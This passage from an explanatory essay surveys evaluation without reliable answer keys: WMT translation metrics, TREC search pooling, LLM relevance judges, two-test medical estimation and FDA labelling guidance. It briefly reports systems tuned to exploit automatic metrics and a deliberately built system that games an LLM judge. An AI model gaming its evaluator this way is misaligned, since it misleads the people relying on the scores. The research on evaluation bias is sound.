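The verifiers in Open Problems are the hardest to classify because they contain no answers, but people write a separate one for each problem, like the tests in a coding benchmark. A mistake in a verifier can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, as can a mistake in an answer key. FrontierMath Erdős uses the same checker for every problem, so people supply only the questions. Forecasting needs human labels when the outcome is disputable. For example, if the question is whether a ceasefire will hold and there are scattered shots on the border, someone has to decide whether it held.

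The two strictly label-free kinds of test cover conjectures that someone can state in Lean and questions that events will settle soon enough to be useful. Many of UQ's questions fit neither description. In some of its science-fiction questions, someone describes a partly remembered plot and asks for the book's title, and that person may be the only one who can recognize the right answer.

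## What happened when translation, search and medicine scored without answer keys

Researchers in translation, search and medicine have all had to compare systems or tests without fully reliable answers. Translation has moved furthest from answer keys. Its main yearly contest now runs partly without human-written translations, though people still decide who wins.

### Scoring a translation with and without a reference

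WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, works much like DARPA's speech contests. Teams translate the same texts, and people rate the results. Other teams enter automatic metrics, which WMT ranks by how well they agree with the human ratings.

Traditional metrics compare a machine translation with a reference, a professional translator's version of the same text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Non parliamo italiano", mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" when the reference is "We don't speak Italian." The metric chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two sentences share, would give the mistranslation credit for "don't speak". An acceptable translation, "None of us knows Italian", would lose points for using different words from the reference.

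Newer metrics try to compare meanings. COMET is a language model trained on past human ratings to predict a score from the original text, the translation and the reference. COMETKiwi, also trained on human ratings, predicts a score from only the original and the translation. An evaluator can also ask a general model such as GPT-4.1 to grade a translation against the original, which doesn't require a reference either.

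For most translations in 2025, people marked the errors and then scored the translation from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect). Lavie and colleagues compared the scores from 48 automatic raters with those human scores. The system figures below show roughly how often a rater agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better, so guessing would give about 0.5. The passage figures measure similar agreement about translations of a single passage.

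| Method | Systems, with reference | Systems, without | Passages, with reference | Passages, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | – | 0.554 | – |
| COMET / COMETKiwi (2022) | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| TASER (uses OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.849 | – | 0.489 |

All three methods tested both with and without a reference translation did better with one. But GPT-4.1 ranked translation systems as well as any other rater without seeing a reference. It was much weaker at scoring single passages, where chrF, a simple character-counting method from 2015, beat nearly every other method. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and couldn't fully explain it, though the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years.

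One control saw only the translation, so it couldn't check the meaning against the source. It still scored 0.572 on systems, better than COMETKiwi's 0.526, so COMETKiwi may have been rewarding fluent writing more than accurate translation.

Some of the trouble came from translation systems that were optimized for the metrics. A team can generate many translations and submit the one a metric scores highest, which raises its score on similar metrics whether or not readers would notice an improvement. When Lavie and colleagues left out such systems, COMET's agreement with human judgments rose from 0.709 to 0.770. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic results may favour these systems, and that the human ranking will replace them.

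### When the reference is worse than the machine

A reference translation is a useful standard only if it is good. WMT can check this because its annotators rate the human reference along with the machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles the results for language pairs in which annotators had classified every error. In 2022 and 2023, the reference came first in five of six pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of the three, and annotators found at least one error in 19% to 42% of its segments.

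Machines had not overtaken translators everywhere. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used the simpler 0-to-100 ratings and found the human reference in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. This result covers different pairs from the previous one and, unlike it, counts a tie for first place as a success for the reference. Still, evaluators could no longer assume that the reference was better than the systems they scored against it.

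Kim and colleagues added errors to reference translations to test how much a bad reference matters. In one test they swapped names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. None of the metrics reliably detected the errors, even those that were also given the original text. The swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems.

WMT changed its references in response to problems like these. WMT26 (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) supports the first change. Its automatic judge ranked human-corrected translations first on average and placed translations that people had written from scratch in the middle of the table. Because the judge is a model,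 its ranking may partly reflect a bias toward machine-like wording.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) built references from machine translations for ten pairs that had no human reference. Seven models translated each document, usually with several prompts, and three reference-free metrics scored the translations. A program then picked one translation per document.

About 145 of the 3,277 documents picked by an early version of the program were in the wrong language. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, and the metrics had scored them above correct translations. Letting the candidates vote didn't fully solve this, because several models could make the same mistake and their translations would then support each other. The team fixed the problem with a language detector, which doesn't measure translation quality.

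The finished machine-made references worked fairly well for ranking translation systems. Kanojia and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On the passages that also had a human translation from scratch, chrF scores based on the machine-made references had a τ of 0.83 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for scores based on the human translation. Across all 16 pairs in the study, the τ for the machine-made references was only 0.63.

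Using the chosen translations as references also favoured GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of them. It ranked first when chrF scored systems against these references, but eighth with human raters. Some of the chosen translations were also poor. Where the program had picked a specialized open model's translations, people rated them 14 to 17 points below those of the strongest systems in the contest.

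WMT came to rely less on human references and more on human ratings. In earlier years, the organizers used automatic scores to drop weak systems before people rated the rest. For 2026, they planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to stop publishing a preliminary automatic ranking. In the separate contest for metrics, WMT26 (2026) dropped English–Korean because it couldn't get human ratings, and kept Czech–Ukrainian, which had ratings but no reference. In a new task that forbids references, systems have to find translations that need no correction, and WMT26 (2026) marks them against labels from human raters.

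Cost was one reason for these changes, since professional translations are expensive and WMT covers more languages each year. But references had always been expensive. The organizers seem to have changed their minds because their yearly comparison, which scored the references alongside the machine translations, showed when the references stopped being reliably better. A field that never scores its answer key this way could miss that point for years.

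### How search engines share a pool of judgements

A search engine's answer key is a list of the documents that are relevant to each query. In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, researchers could judge all 1,400 documents for each of 225 queries. Document collections soon became too large for this. One 2003 test at TREC, the search workshops that NIST runs, had 50 queries and about 528,000 documents, so a complete key would have required about 26 million judgements.

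TREC uses a shortcut known as pooling:

1. Every team runs its system on the same queries and submits a ranked list of documents for each.
2. The organizers take the top 100 or so from each list and remove duplicates. The result is the pool.
3. Human assessors judge each document in the pool.
4. The scoring program treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant.

The fourth step is often wrong. *Using supervised machine learning to automatically build relevance judgments* (2017) describes tests by Justin Zobel in which pools contained only 50% to 70% of the relevant documents. But making the pool larger barely changed how systems scored, so TREC had good reason to accept an incomplete key. The shortcut is less fair to later systems, which get no credit for relevant documents that none of the original teams found.

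Pooling is also slow. In one contest at NTCIR, a similar series of workshops in Japan, teams submitted results on 1 August 2006 and got their scores on 29 November (Sakai and Lin, 2010, *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*).

Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Judgments*, tried ranking search systems without human assessors. They built a pool as usual, picked documents from it at random and treated those as relevant. This was plausible because researchers already knew that different assessors, who often disagree about single documents, tend to produce similar rankings of systems. The method worked better if the pool kept its duplicates, so that a document returned by 30 systems was 30 times as likely to be picked as one returned by a single system.

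*On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, by Aslam and Savell, reports that the resulting rankings had a τ of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the official ones in five years of TREC data. The share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so the method misordered roughly a quarter to a third of all pairs of systems. Worse, it consistently ranked the best systems among the poor ones.

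Aslam and Savell explained this with an even simpler method. They measured the overlap between two systems' results as the number of documents both returned, divided by the number that either returned:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_A \cup R_B|}$$

Then they ranked each system by its average similarity to the others. The ranking closely matched the one from the random method, with a τ of 0.75 to 0.86. They concluded that both methods measured "popularity" instead of "performance". A very bad system is unpopular because it returns irrelevant documents, but a very good system is also unpopular, because it finds documents that the others miss.

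Agreement formulas for language models have the same weakness when the weaker models share mistakes, but in search the error mostly affected the systems researchers cared about most. Sakai and Lin later found that counting how many systems returned each document worked as well as any more sophisticated method. They suggested using the counts only as a forecast for teams to work with while they waited for the human results.

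TREC kept its human assessors. Soboroff and colleagues had seen little use for their method there, because TREC was already committed to human judgements. Researchers also found that they could reproduce TREC rankings with a τ above 0.9 and 95% fewer human judgements by choosing the documents that best distinguish one system from another.

### The argument over model-made judgements

Language models revived the idea because they can read a document and decide whether it answers a query. In 2024 Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, reported in *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that models labelled search results as accurately as human workers did. They chose the model and its instructions by comparing its labels with feedback from real searchers. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the labels unpredictably,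 so they still wanted good human labels to check the model's labels against.

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's assessors at TREC with UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to grade how well a passage answers a query. The study ranked 77 sets of results from 19 teams, once with the assessors' grades and once with UMBRELA's. The two rankings agreed with a τ of about 0.9, far above what random judgements had achieved. Having people correct the model's work didn't bring the rankings any closer. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judgements for comparing systems.

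But a τ of 0.9 leaves room for serious mistakes. With 77 entries, about 146 of the 2,926 pairs would be in the wrong order. Those errors matter little if they are spread evenly or affect near-ties, but they could also put the top 17 entries in exactly the reverse order. A high τ therefore doesn't show that the judge can pick the winner. The 2001 method's errors were concentrated at the top.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) argues that a model judge favours systems resembling itself. Many search engines use a language model to put their final results in order. If an engine uses the same model and instructions as the judge, it will put first whatever the judge rates highest, and its score will be nearly perfect even if users hate the results. Clarke and Dietz entered a system designed to exploit this, and the automatic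 judge overrated it. They also simulated every team using the model judge UMBRELA for its final ordering, and found that this distorted the rankings. In experiments for *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that model judges favoured search systems built on language models even when nobody was trying to cheat. The judges also had trouble detecting small differences in quality.

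Ian Soboroff, who tried to do without human judgements in 2001, is now one of the main defenders of keeping them. He also helped test UMBRELA. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), he accepts that human judging is expensive, since a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks. He objects to using LLMs instead because a test is limited by whoever makes its judgements, so it can't show that a future search engine is better than the judge.

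Both sides may be right about their own situations. Bing can compare its labels with what searchers want and replace the judge when the labels are wrong, so low cost is a good reason to switch. TREC's judgements have to stay useful for years, including for systems that don't exist yet. Researchers who score those systems against a 2024 model's labels may have no new human judgements to reveal its errors.

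### Two medical tests and two populations

Medicine often has no perfect test to compare a new one with. Doctors want to know a test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. To calculate either figure, they need to know who is infected.

Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* how to estimate them without knowing this for anyone. Their method needs two tests and two populations in which the disease is not equally common. If a share $\pi_k$ of population $k$ is infected, the share that tests positive on both is

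$$\pi_k\,Se_1 Se_2 + (1-\pi_k)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. The first term counts infected people whom both tests detect, and the second counts uninfected people whom both tests wrongly flag. Similar equations cover the people who test positive on only one test.

Testing one population leaves five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the infection rate. The results give only three independent numbers, because the shares for the four possible outcomes must add up to 100%. A second population gives three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its infection rate. The two populations together give six equations, just enough to solve for the six unknowns.

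Hui and Walter estimated the accuracy of two tuberculosis skin tests without knowing who was infected. In a US school district, 14 of 555 people tested positive on both tests and 13 on only one. In a sanatorium, 887 of 1,322 tested positive on both and 68 on only one. From these results, they estimated infection rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. They also estimated that each test detected about 97% of infections and gave a negative result for at least 98% of uninfected people.

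As with the agreement formula for language models, the user has to assume that the tests are better than guessing. The user also has to assume that the tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful here because both skin tests measure a reaction to the same kind of protein, and people exposed to related bacteria can react to either. Shared false positives would make both tests seem more accurate than they are. Since there are as many unknowns as equations, the user can't detect this problem from the data.

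The remaining assumption is that each test is equally accurate in both populations. That may fail if sanatorium patients are sicker and react more strongly. It could also easily fail if an evaluator used two AI judges as the tests and two batches of answers as the populations. In the solar-cell study, Claude's error rates depended heavily on which set-up's answers it was judging.

Such methods have become especially popular in veterinary medicine, where a definitive diagnosis may require killing the animal. The World Organisation for Animal Health accepts them for validating tests when no good reference standard exists. Experts still have to choose the populations and argue that the assumptions are reasonable.

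### What the FDA lets a company claim

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "reference standard" for the best available method of deciding whether someone has a condition. The method can combine several tests with the patient's later history. In its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the FDA recommends that a company without a reference standard report how often its diagnostic test agrees with an existing one, and avoid the words "sensitivity" and "specificity".

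An invented example shows why the wording matters. A company tries a new test and an old one on 1,000 people. Both are positive for 80 people, both are negative for 900, and only the new test is positive for the other 20. Those 20 results are false alarms if the old test is always right, but infections the old test missed if the new one is always right. The data would be the same either way, so the company can report only that the new test agreed with 100% of the old test's positives and 97.8% of its negatives.

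The FDA also advises against checking the 20 disputed people with a third test and correcting the table. Doing so can only raise the new test's overall agreement or leave it unchanged, because nobody rechecks the 980 people on whom the first two tests agreed. If both tests missed an infection, it stays hidden. The audit-then-score method for correcting AI answer keys has the same bias.

The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it, so the FDA was able to change practice without a better or cheaper test. Doctors and regulators still have to agree on what counts as having the disease, which is the hardest decision.
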